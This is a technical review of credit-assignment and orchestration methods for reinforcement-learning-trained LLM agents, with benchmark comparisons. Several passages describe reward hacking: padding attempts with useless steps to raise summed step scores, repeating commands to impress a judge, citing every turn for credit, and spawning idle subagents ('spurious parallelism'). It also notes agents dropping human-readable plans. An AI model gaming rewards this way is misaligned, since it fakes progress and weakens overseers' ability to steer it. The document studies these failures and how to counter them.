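Another approach trains a critic, as PPO does, to predict how well an attempt will end. ArCHer, published in 2024, uses a critic that estimates $Q(s_t, a_t)$, the expected return after the agent takes the whole turn $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The language model then learns which tokens to write within the turn, using the critic's estimates as rewards.

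ArCHer's critic learns by temporal differences, which means adjusting each prediction towards the next one. For a critic that estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state, the error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the critic estimates a 60% chance of success before the Lisbon agent tries to book the €190 room, and 20% after the agent finds that someone has taken it. The error is −0.4, although trying to book was sensible. Over many attempts, the critic can learn that such bookings usually work. The estimate $Q$ for booking then stays high, and one unlucky attempt lowers it only slightly.

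A critic can generalise to states that the agent visits only once. ArCHer can also train its critic on stored attempts from older versions of the policy. The main weakness is that the critic learns partly from its own predictions, so a mistake about a late state can spread to earlier ones. A common compromise combines the errors from later turns:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

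With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage relies on the critic's next prediction to estimate all later rewards. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the actual rewards replace them, which makes the estimate noisy again.

Tan and colleagues point out that a critic as large as the policy takes a lot of memory and can be unstable to train. In results they quote, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 54.4% of ALFWorld tasks with PPO and 72.8% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with PPO, at 80.4% compared with 77.6% for GRPO.

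Those results provide little evidence about ArCHer, which works with whole turns. Zhang lists multi-turn dialogue as ArCHer's main test and reports that ArCHer learned effective policies where PPO, using a score for the whole attempt, failed.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt. For maths problems, developers can train one without human labels by having a language model continue from a given step several times. If three of four continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a label of 0.75 or simply counts as correct.

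For an agent, every continuation needs a working copy of the environment. Starting a browser or loading a software project can take seconds or minutes, and nobody can restore a live booking site to its state ten turns earlier. AgentPRM, from 2025, avoids the extra continuations by training its scorer with temporal differences, as ArCHer does. According to Zhang, this training was eight times as sample-efficient as training on labels from repeated continuations. However, it introduces the same kind of error that affects other critics.

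A policy can also learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes. If an attempt's value is the sum of its step scores, the policy can raise it by adding harmless but useless steps. Steps scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 add up to 1.7, and one more useless step scored 0.8 raises the total to 2.5. PURE, a method for maths, uses the lowest step score instead, so the value stays at 0.1 until the policy fixes the bad step.

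In October 2026, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, replaced some of this guesswork with code. Their agent first writes a plan for the task, and a language model turns the plan into stages with explicit goals. Where possible, a program in Python or Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, tests whether the agent met a stage's goal. A language model judges the rest. The reward for a step is then

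$$r = \alpha + 0.5\beta \ \text{ after a success}, \qquad r = \alpha + 0.2\beta \ \text{ after a failure}$$

where $\alpha$ is +1 or −1 for the whole task and $\beta$ is +1 or −1 for the stage. A successful attempt earns at least 0.5 per step from this formula and a failed one at most −0.8, so finishing stages can't pay better than finishing the task.

A separate check catches behaviour such as repeating a command to impress the judge, and lowers the reward for the step where it occurs to −1 or less, even if the attempt succeeds. Wang and colleagues apply these extra rewards only when none of a group of attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do, since plain GRPO learns little from such groups. They also compare steps only with other steps from the same stage.

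The resulting 27-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% on the command-line tasks of TerminalBench-2.1. Across three benchmarks, the trained models beat their starting models by 9.89% on average. That comparison covers the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much the stage rewards improved on ordinary GRPO.

### Credit in hindsight

HCAPO, which Tan and colleagues released in March 2026, scores turns after the attempt is over. The idea is that an action mattered if it looks more likely once one knows that the attempt succeeded. In theory, the credit is

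$$Q^{H}_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R(\tau), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, s_{\text{final}})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $h$ is the probability of the action given the successful final state, and $\pi$ is its probability without that knowledge. If the ratio is above 1, the turn gets extra credit.

HCAPO estimates $h$ by putting the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measuring how likely the model then finds the action. It divides $h$ by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the attempt instead of measuring $\pi$ directly. It then limits the ratio to a fixed range and adds the normalised result to the GRPO advantage. The scoring takes about 8.3% of training time, since the model only reads existing text and doesn't generate any.

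This shortcut can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the final click on "book" has a probability of 95% with or without hindsight, while the probability of choosing a good hotel rises from 20% to 60% with hindsight. The true ratios are 1 for the click and 3 for the hotel. The shortcut instead divides each hindsight probability by their average, 77.5%, which gives 1.23 for the click and 0.77 for the hotel. The method would then favour the click, which was likely anyway, over the more important choice of hotel.

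HCAPO also does little to credit good turns in failed attempts. If the reward for failure is 0, then $Q^H$ is 0 for every turn, good or bad.

HCAPO's results are nonetheless slightly better than GiGPO's. On ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.4%, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO, and an optional step that spreads credit between neighbouring turns raised this to 96.9%. Agents trained with HCAPO also needed fewer steps on WebShop, about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

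In *Self-Credit*, a method from Meta (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent summarises its work whenever the conversation grows too long and cites the turns that supplied critical evidence. If the attempt succeeds, training gives the cited turns extra credit. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the program compares similar turns across attempts. It removes the extra credit if failed attempts also cite a similar turn, and strengthens the penalty for turns that several failed attempts and no successful ones cite.

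On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions take many searches, Self-Credit beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The competing methods included GRPO and GiGPO. The test has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions.

### Mixing levels of credit

Whole-attempt credit is crude but uses all the attempts at a task, while credit at a shared state is more specific but may rest on only two or three visits. GACA, from September 2026, adjusts the balance at every turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the advantage as

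$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^{E}_t + \lambda_t A^{S}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

where $A^E_t$ and $A^S_t$ are the two parts of GiGPO. The number $c_t$ measures how surprising the model's response was. It is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, divided by the average for the attempt. For a routine response with half the average surprise, $\lambda_t$ is 0.625. For one with twice the average, it is 1, and all the credit comes from the shared state.

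The reasoning is that an uncertain model is more likely to be at a step where it could take different actions. An experiment with 64 states from ALFWorld supported this. When the model responded repeatedly from the same state, two responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time in the more surprising states and 10.4% in the less surprising ones. But unusual wording also counts as surprise, even if the action is routine. The calculation takes 0.09 seconds in a training cycle of about 372 seconds.

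These are the reported success rates for Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | ALFWorld 1.5B | ALFWorld 7B | WebShop 1.5B | WebShop 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% or 67.4% | 72.8% or 75.2% |
| GiGPO, later version | 93.3% | 95.6% | 73.2% | 77.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
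| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

GiGPO has two WebShop figures because the papers on HCAPO and GACA quote different ones, possibly for different variants of the method. The later version of GiGPO used updated training software and a longer history window, and allowed 30 steps on WebShop instead of 15. Its ALFWorld result with the small model was 6.6 points better than the original, although the way it assigned credit had not changed. Small differences between rows are therefore weak evidence about which credit method is best.

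GACA's own controls are more informative. With only whole-attempt credit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85.9% on ALFWorld. This method is essentially GRPO, but it scored 13 points higher than the GRPO figure in the table. More than half of GACA's apparent 24-point lead over GRPO must therefore come from differences other than credit assignment, such as longer training or choosing the best checkpoint.

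Success was 84.6% with credit from shared states alone, 93.1% with the best fixed mixture and 96.9% with the adaptive mixture. Randomly reassigning the surprise scores within each attempt reduced success to 88.5%. These results support combining the two kinds of credit. The evidence for adjusting the mixture is weaker, because the adaptive mixture's 3.8-point lead over the best fixed one amounts to about five of the 128 test tasks. The 96.9% result also comes from the best checkpoint in a single training run, which had reached 92.2% halfway through.

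### Shortening the problem

Developers can also make credit easier to assign by giving the agent a shorter task at first. *AgentGym-RL*, a framework for training agents, limits the number of turns early in training and raises the limit in stages. In its web-search experiments, a constant limit of ten turns often led to collapse, with the agent repeating itself, while a limit of five kept training stable but restricted what the agent could achieve. Starting with a low limit and raising it led to higher final rewards. In a system with several agents, developers can also freeze the subagents so that only the orchestrator's decisions need credit.

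This works only if the agent can finish some tasks within the early limit, since GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails.

Starting near the goal avoids that problem. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a successful example of each task, place the agent near the end of it, and let the agent practise finishing. Once it succeeds reliably, they move the starting point back a few steps. For the trip, the agent might first learn to confirm a booking, then to book the hotel, and eventually to search for flights. In a later stage, the agent always begins at the real start and explores routes that the examples don't cover.

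Du and colleagues also split each attempt into two parts. The agent makes eight short runs from the starting point, and the program notes which distinct states they reach. From each of these states $e$, the agent then tries to finish the task twice. If $\hat{V}(e)$ is the share of those tries that succeed, the opening moves that led to $e$ receive

$$A^{L}(e) = \hat{V}(e) - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{e'} m(e')\,\hat{V}(e')$$

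where $m(e')$ is the number of runs that reached state $e'$. Suppose six runs reach a state from which both tries succeed, and two reach a state from which one try succeeds. The baseline is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/8 = 0.875, so the first group gets +0.125 and the second −0.375. The remaining moves get their own credit, by comparison with the other try from the same state. A good opening can therefore earn positive credit even if the agent later makes a mistake.

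The 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 90.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 80.2% of WebShop tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 96.1% and 82.6%. Du and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers. Plain GRPO doesn't use successful examples or restarts, so part of the advantage may come from these.

The paper's own comparison on WebShop, using the smaller model, adds the components one at a time. Moving the start backwards gave 68.8%, adding the exploration stage gave 74.7%, and splitting the credit as well gave 80.2%. However, if every try from every state in a group fails, both kinds of credit are zero and the agent learns nothing from that group.

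### When a text log can't settle the credit

The restarts also address a more basic problem. Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from a log of text, actions and results even whether an action helped or hurt, however many attempts the log contains.

The proof uses a hidden coin flip. Suppose a booking site shows a banner that recommends paying by card on half of all days and by bank transfer on the other half. The agent always follows the banner and the payment always succeeds, but the log doesn't record the banner. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

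- In the first world, cards work every day, but transfers work only on the days when the banner recommends them. Always paying by card would succeed 100% of the time and always paying by transfer 50%, so the effect of choosing the card is +0.5.
- In the second world, transfers work every day, but cards work only when the banner recommends them. The effect of choosing the card is −0.5.

The log does not record what would have happened if the agent had ignored the banner, so no method that uses only the log can determine whether responding to the banner changed the outcome.

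The example only works if the agent's choice is linked to something missing from the log. If the log contains everything the model received, and the model picks randomly between card and transfer given that information, the attempts work like a small experiment, and averaging enough of them would show which choice is better. This is why the policy gradient is still correct on average when the agent can't see the whole environment.

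The problem returns when a method discards part of the context. GiGPO treats two visits to the same payment page as equivalent, even if the agents arrived with different budgets. If agents with more money tend to choose cards, cards may look better than they are. A hindsight score has a different weakness. It relies on the model's rating of an action without testing any alternative.

Restoring the environment provides the missing comparison. If $z$ is the complete state just before the action, the quantity to measure is

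$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{after } a) - R(\text{after } a') \mid z\right]$$

The developer restores everything to how it was before the action, runs the actual action $a$ and an alternative $a'$ from that point, and lets the same policy finish the task both times. Zhang shows that the average difference in outcome is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if the grading and turn limit are also the same. The effect still depends on the alternative and on the policy that finishes the task. Booking a hotel early may help an agent that searches badly later but make no difference for one that searches well.

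Testing a different action at an earlier turn requires restoring the environment as well as the text the model saw, because a room that was available to book then may have sold since. A software project in a sandbox can be fully restored, but running the continuations takes a lot of compute. Testing two actions at each of 64 turns, with four continuations for each action, takes 512 continuations. If these average 32 turns, assigning credit within a single attempt takes about 16,000 turns. A more practical option is to restore a small sample of states and check whether a method that needs less compute gives similar answers there.

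### How long the tested tasks are

According to Zhang, researchers have evaluated credit-assignment methods on attempts of about 5 to 30 turns. The experiments above mostly fall within that range. They usually limit WebShop attempts to 15 turns and ALFWorld attempts to 50, and a limit of only ten turns made training unstable in *AgentGym-RL*.

Finer credit should matter more on longer tasks, and Zhang expects it to justify the extra computing power there. But Zhang found no systematic comparison of finer credit with using the same computing power for more attempts. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in detail, only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget of their baselines, and only ten repeated the training to see how much the results varied.

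Splitting a task into levels, as ArCHer does with turns and tokens, might help with much longer tasks, though Zhang suspects two levels won't be enough. A developer training an agent for 300-turn jobs would have to extrapolate from tasks that mostly take 30 turns or fewer.

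## Learning when to plan and how to divide the work

A script usually fixes when an agent plans and how it divides a task. An agent can also learn to make both decisions itself.

The main evidence on learning when to plan comes from a study of an 8-billion-parameter open model playing a survival game. For dividing work, it comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 to assign tasks to other agents. Anyone can download the model, but Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), omits details that outsiders would need to repeat the training.

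### What a new plan is worth

A ReAct prompt can require a thought before every action, while a plan-then-execute script plans once at the start. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe each new plan as having a benefit and a cost, which both depend on the situation. At step $t$, the agent has a context $c_t$, which includes its latest observation and recent history, and an old plan $p_{t-1}$. The benefit of writing a new plan $p_t$ is

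$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right]$$

where $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given plan, and the average is over the plans the model might write. The cost has three parts:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The token cost grows with the length of the plan. Latency is the cost of delay, which matters for a robot but not in a game that waits for the player. Noise is the harm from changing course too often, which Paglieri and colleagues write as

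$$C_{\text{noise}} = k\, f_p\,(1 - \bar{Q}_p)$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans, and $k$ sets the scale. If the average quality is 0.6 out of 1, the penalty is $0.4k$ for planning at every step and $0.1k$ for planning at every fourth step. If the plans were perfect, the penalty would be zero however often the agent replanned.

Suppose the Lisbon agent has just learned that the €190 room is gone. Its old plan now has a 20% chance of success and a new one would have 70%, so with a reward of 1 for success, replanning raises the expected reward by 0.5. If a plan takes 100 tokens and each token carries a penalty of 0.0005, the total penalty is only 0.05, so replanning is worthwhile. One turn earlier, the old plan had a 75% chance and a new one would have had 76%, so replanning would have gained only 0.01, which is less than the penalty.

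Plans become less useful as the situation changes, and detailed plans do so faster than general ones. If a €190 room is no longer available, an agent can't follow the plan "book the €190 room", but it can still follow "find somewhere to sleep for under €480".

The agent never calculates these quantities. The formulas explain why planning at the right time should improve performance, and the agent is supposed to learn that timing through reinforcement learning, because badly timed plans lower its reward.

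### How often untrained models should plan

Paglieri and colleagues first tested fixed planning schedules without any training, prompting Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to plan at every step, at regular intervals or never. One test was Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters to unlock 22 achievements. In the other, the agent had to find a target in a network while seeing only nearby nodes. They ran each setting 100 times.

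In Crafter, the model earned 0.343 of the maximum reward without planning, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. If the reward counts achievements, planning every four steps earned about 0.8 more achievements than never planning. Planning at every step used about 38,800 output tokens, compared with 11,500 for planning every four steps and 560 for never planning.

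In the network, the agent that planned constantly was the most likely to return to the node it had just left. This supports the idea that frequent planning makes an agent change plans too often, but the agent that never planned also backtracked a lot.

Planning at an intermediate frequency did not always work best in Paglieri and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that on every task it clearly beats both extremes. On the network task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best either without plans or with a plan every 16 steps, which almost always meant a single plan at the start. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama got much worse at Crafter the more it planned. The noise formula could explain this, since a model that writes poor plans loses more by writing them often.

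An agent on a fixed schedule also can't plan in response to events. If it plans every four steps, it may have to wait three steps after a monster appears to plan again. Telling models to plan only when necessary did not reliably solve this, because they often planned at every step or not at all.

### Two stages of training in Crafter

Paglieri and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when to plan. The 70-billion-parameter model served as the teacher and played 1,024 games. In each game it planned at a fixed interval, chosen at random between 2 and 12 steps, using a mixture of 16 planning prompts. Some prompts were instructions to identify the next subgoal, and others were instructions to compare approaches or work out how to find missing information.

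The smaller model then learned to imitate the teacher, but with the same prompt at every step. The prompt included an instruction to write a new plan only if there was no plan or the old one needed changing. The model could start its reply with a plan or go straight to an action, so no separate program decided when it should plan.

These examples mainly taught the student to plan at some steps and act on the existing plan at others. They could not teach it the best times to plan, because the teacher's schedule was arbitrary. The second stage, reinforcement learning with PPO on the game's rewards, could then favour planning at useful times.

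For comparison, another copy of the model learned from the same games with the plans removed, and then had the same kind of reinforcement learning. Two more copies skipped the imitation stage. These are the scores in Crafter:

| Training | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

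Without the imitation stage, the model performed worse when trained to plan than when trained not to plan. That planner also wrote about 10,800 tokens, more than six times as many as the planner trained with both stages. A policy that starts out making bad plans at bad times gets little useful feedback about good plans.

Imitation also accounts for most of the final advantage. The planner was already ahead by 0.057 after that stage, and reinforcement learning widened the gap to 0.089. The plans probably helped the student because they explained the teacher's actions. Someone watching a player walk east can predict the next ten moves more easily if they know the player is looking for iron.

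The fully trained planner scored slightly higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model with its best schedule (0.387 compared with 0.379) and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The difference in score is less than a fifth of an achievement, so the reduction in tokens is the more important result. Only the small model had trained on this game, so the comparison is weak evidence about planning in general.

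A more serious gap is that none of the trained agents planned on a fixed schedule. A trained agent that planned occasionally beat one that never planned, but the experiment did not test whether learned timing beats a simple rule, such as planning every ten steps, in an agent with the same training.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the timing improved. During reinforcement learning, the agent planned less often and wrote shorter plans. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, found modest increases in the share of plans completed within 15 steps (from 16% to 20%) and the share of new plans with a good reason behind them (from 35% to 41%).

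The timing of planning also depended on the strength of the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. With a weak penalty, the agent drifted towards writing one plan at the beginning of the game and never revising it. With a strong penalty, it kept making invalid moves. Intermediate values worked well.

### Charging for tokens

Paglieri and colleagues include a penalty for tokens in their theory, but they did not apply one in their main runs. When they penalised long replies, invalid actions and frequent planning in early experiments, the agents often stopped planning altogether. The researchers therefore removed the penalties and let the game's rewards determine how often the agents planned.

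A separate test compared no penalty with penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 per token. If an achievement is worth 1, as in the standard game, a 100-token plan would reduce the reward by a tenth of an achievement at the lower penalty and by half of one at the higher penalty. With the penalties, the agents wrote fewer and shorter plans, and their scores barely changed.

Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agents had absorbed the planning into their weights and no longer needed to write it down. Another explanation is that written plans help a model learn the game but add little once it plays well. Either way, an agent that scores well may have stopped writing plans that a person can read.

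Moonshot found a different problem with token limits when it trained models to reason more briefly. Models trained under a rigid limit often could not use extra tokens later, even on harder problems. *Kimi K2.5* describes a solution that alternates between training phases with no such limit and phases in which a correct answer over the limit earns no reward. The limit applies only to problems that the model already solves often enough. An earlier Kimi model wrote 25% to 30% fewer tokens after this training, with almost no loss in performance. Paglieri and colleagues did not try such a schedule in Crafter, but it could discourage needless plans without penalizing an agent for planning when a task is still difficult.

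### Plans written by a person

The trained agent acts on a plan in its context, so a person can replace that plan with their own. Paglieri and colleagues tested this with human-written plans in 20 games. In the successful game they describe, the person told the agent to look for iron in the east, find a place for a crafting table and furnace, put them close together, make an iron pickaxe and then collect a diamond.

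The agent collected the diamond, which completes the game. It had never done so alone in 100 runs. In another game, it followed instructions to enter a cave and block the entrance with stone to survive the night, which it had not done during training either.

The human plans supplied knowledge that the agent lacked. In one of its own games, the agent correctly planned to make an iron pickaxe and collected the iron, but tried to make it without a furnace nearby. The person's instruction to put the furnace close to the table prevented this mistake.

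Reinforcement learning seems to have made the agent easier to guide. The trained agent made fewer mistakes in combat and followed the person's plans more closely than the untrained and imitation-only models did. But the successful game came after about 20 attempts, so these results show what the agent could do with help more than how reliably it followed instructions.

Developers have a reason to keep written plans even when the plans no longer affect the agent's score. If a token penalty teaches the agent to act without a written plan, people lose an easy way to redirect it.

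### One orchestrator and many subagents

An agent that plans well can still be slow if it has to do everything in sequence. Suppose the Lisbon traveller wants a report on where to stay. One agent could research Alfama, then Baixa, then Belém, or an orchestrator could give each neighbourhood to a different subagent and combine their answers.

In Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator can search, browse and run code like an ordinary agent, and also has two tools for delegating. One creates a subagent with a name and instructions, and the other gives it a task. Each subagent works in its own context and sends back a single message. Kimi's launch announcement describes swarms of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, with no roles or workflow set in advance.

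Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents run on fixed copies of an earlier version of the model, and the training algorithm treats their messages as observations, like web pages. Moonshot says it freezes the subagents because credit is otherwise unclear and training unstable. If the Alfama and Baixa subagents do good work but the Belém subagent invents its prices, the report may fail, and a shared outcome reward would discourage the good work along with the bad. If all the agents were learning at once, the orchestrator would also have to adapt to subagents whose behaviour kept changing.

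The drawback is that the subagents do not improve. The orchestrator may also learn habits, such as giving very detailed instructions, that suit these subagents but may work less well with others.

Other developers train the lead agent and subagents together. In *WideSeek-R1* (2026), all the agents share one set of weights but have separate contexts, and reinforcement learning improves both roles at the same time. The lead agent writes a prompt for each subtask, waits for all the subagents to finish and then takes its next turn.

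### The three rewards

Moonshot found that an orchestrator trained with only an outcome reward tends to do all the work itself, and called this serial collapse. This could happen because the model starts out bad at delegating. Attempts that use subagents would then fail more often, so training would make them rarer, and the model would get fewer chances to learn how to delegate well.

To prevent this, *Kimi K2.5* adds two bonuses to the reward for the task itself:

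$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

- $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents.
- $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it when subagents complete their subtasks.
- $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the success and quality of the final result.

An orchestrator can earn the first bonus by creating dozens of subagents that do nothing useful, a form of reward hacking that Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second bonus is meant to discourage this, but an orchestrator could still earn both by asking twenty subagents a trivial question. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ therefore shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the result.

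Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify even a tiny bonus, so shrinking the weights might not be enough to reduce the bonuses' influence. Kimi's formula subtracts the group's average reward without this division, so the bonuses gradually lose influence as the weights fall. Moonshot does not disclose the weights or how quickly it reduced them.

Moonshot's choice of tasks also encouraged parallel work. It wrote prompts that involved wide searches, long documents and large numbers of downloads, which a single agent could hardly finish within its budget. None of the prompts included an instruction to use subagents, but the model learned to delegate on tasks where delegating would usually help.

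### Critical steps

The budget itself also favours parallel work. Instead of counting every step by every agent, Moonshot counts critical steps, which approximate how long the user has to wait:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t + \max_i n_{t,i}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the total over $T$ stages. In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps, usually one, and subagent $i$ takes $n_{t,i}$. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts toward $C$, because the subagents work at the same time.

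Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to assign the three Lisbon neighbourhoods, and the subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The agents take 53 steps in total, but the stage has 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 52 steps of research more evenly, into 17, 17 and 18, the number of critical steps falls to 19.

With a limit of 25 critical steps, the even split would finish, but the uneven split would run out of steps, as would a single agent doing all 52 steps alone. The limit therefore makes the task result reward good division even after the bonus for creating subagents is gone.

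But this measure does not count wasted work. A fourth subagent could spend 18 steps on an irrelevant neighbourhood without adding a critical step, though the user would still pay for its tokens. The measure also treats all steps as equally long, although opening a large document may take much longer than a quick search.

### What the swarm achieved

Moonshot tested the swarm on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp asks for facts that are difficult to find online. WideSearch asks agents to collect many pieces of information, and its score reflects both how many they find and how many are right. An in-house test, which includes bulk downloads and very long documents, was designed to suit parallel work. All scores are out of 100:

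| Test | Single agent | Single agent that clears its history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| In-house test | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

*Kimi K2.5* emphasises its agent swarm's 17.8-point gain over a single agent on BrowseComp. However, the single agent failed automatically whenever its conversation became too long for the model. A simple scaffold rule that discards the history when it reaches a limit raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points, which reduced the swarm's lead to 3.5 points, based on one run of each. The swarm also had a larger budget in some respects, since the orchestrator could take 15 steps and every subagent up to 100.

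Subagents ease the same problem with long conversations in another way, by keeping the web pages they read out of the orchestrator's context.

The savings in time are larger. On WideSearch, the single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long as the swarm to reach the same score. The advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%, because the single agent's time increased steeply while the swarm's stayed fairly low. The technical report describes these figures as execution time, but Kimi's announcement says they measure critical steps and translate into a reduction of up to 4.5 times in real time. The announcement also reports that running time fell by 80% in internal tests, which would be a fivefold speedup.

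These comparisons set one way of running K2.5 against another, so they can't separate the effect of the orchestrator's training from the effects of the extra agents, the separate contexts and the budgets. A proper test would run K2.5 from before and after that training in the same swarm, with the same subagents and limits, but Moonshot reports no such test.

The closest evidence is a training curve in which accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. This suggests that the orchestrator improved at its training tasks, but it does not show that learning to divide the work caused the improvement, since the bonuses also rewarded parallel work early in training.

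Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed research and company documents up to May 2026 and found no company other than Moonshot that had publicly described training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Zhang judges Moonshot's training impossible to reproduce from the published details. OpenAI and Anthropic document how their coding products run agents in parallel, but not whether they train models to coordinate those agents.

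### Does choosing the division help?

Two smaller pieces of evidence address parts of the missing comparison. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), an orchestrator directed coding agents on five open-ended problems in mathematics and computer systems. It could start many agents at once or have later agents build on earlier results, and adjust the balance between these approaches as it went. It beat the best fixed schedule on four of the five problems, and its own schedule didn't need tuning for each problem. Its decisions added only 7.7% to the output tokens, because the 60 subagents produced most of the output.

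That is evidence for letting a model choose how to divide the work, whether or not it had special training. The result makes sense because a fixed schedule has to use the same width throughout, while an orchestrator can explore many ideas at first and then concentrate on the best one.

In *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), the trained orchestrator largely learned to fit its division of work to the structure of each task, and it created more subagents as tasks became more complex. But a sensible division did not always lead to better results than a single agent, so examining how an orchestrator splits a task is a poor substitute for checking the final answer.

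### SwarmBench as an outside check

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators. Its eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each, include bulk downloads, finding the cause of software failures, exploring a map for treasure and writing long surveys. Every orchestrator used the same scaffold and chose its subagents from the same set of models. It had to rely on those subagents because it could not use the task's tools or solve the task itself, and the scaffold hid some of the task's information from it.

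Kimi K2.5 came ninth, with an average score of 32.8. These are its results on four of the tasks, along with those of three other models:

| Orchestrator | Average of all eight | Bulk downloads | Reading many texts | Wide search | Software failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 87.8 | 48.8 | 38.7 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 46.9 | 31.7 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.4 | 79.5 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 5.0 |
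| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 12.1 | 8.8 |

Kimi did relatively well at diagnosing software failures and finding treasure, coming second to GPT-5.4 on both. More surprisingly, it did badly at bulk downloads, reading many documents, and wide search, which resemble the tasks Moonshot used to train its orchestrator.

Kimi also ran the most subagents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time. So Kimi's tendency to use many subagents seems to have carried over to the new scaffold better than its ability to use them well.

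The measure of time saved also has a weakness, because it counts duplicated work as a saving. It divides the time the work would have taken in sequence by the time it actually took, so three subagents that do the same ten-minute job at once would appear to save twenty minutes, although one would have been enough.

SwarmBench cannot show whether Moonshot's training worked. During training, Kimi used its own tools and subagents and could do some of the work itself. SwarmBench changed all three conditions. It also did not include a version of Kimi without orchestrator training, which might have scored even lower. The other companies may have trained their models to orchestrate without saying so, and GPT-5.4 may be a stronger model overall.

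Its more general finding is that orchestrators are consistently worse at combining results than at splitting the task or assigning the parts. A language model scored each orchestrator on all three. Moonshot's bonuses reward creating subagents and finishing subtasks, but only the score for the final result rewards combining the answers.

Developers can also improve an orchestrator without changing its weights. Gao and colleagues had a model summarise earlier attempts into advice about workflows, useful tricks and each subagent's strengths, then added this advice to the orchestrator's prompt. GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on long surveys, but hardly changed on tasks that involved reading many texts. Advice from GPT-5.4's attempts also helped other models in 14 of 16 tests. The descriptions of the subagents helped most, plausibly because an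 orchestrator needs information about their strengths to assign work well. The advice came from attempts on SwarmBench itself, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

### Credit for creating a subagent

An orchestrator that succeeds after creating a subagent might also have succeeded alone. Zhang's survey of orchestration training identifies this as a basic difficulty, because the record of one attempt cannot show what would have happened without the subagent.

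Comparing several attempts at the same task can help an orchestrator learn when to delegate, as long as some attempts use subagents and others do not. But if the orchestrator delegates in only 5% of its attempts, a group of eight will contain no delegation about two-thirds of the time, and at 1%, 92% of the time. Moonshot's bonus for creating subagents makes delegation common enough for the algorithm to compare it with working alone.

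Such comparisons require many tool calls on large tasks. If each attempt took 1,500 tool calls, the top of Kimi's reported range, a group of eight attempts would take 12,000. Most of the academic methods in Zhang's survey used attempts of 10 to 100 steps, so their results may be of little use for training swarms of that size.

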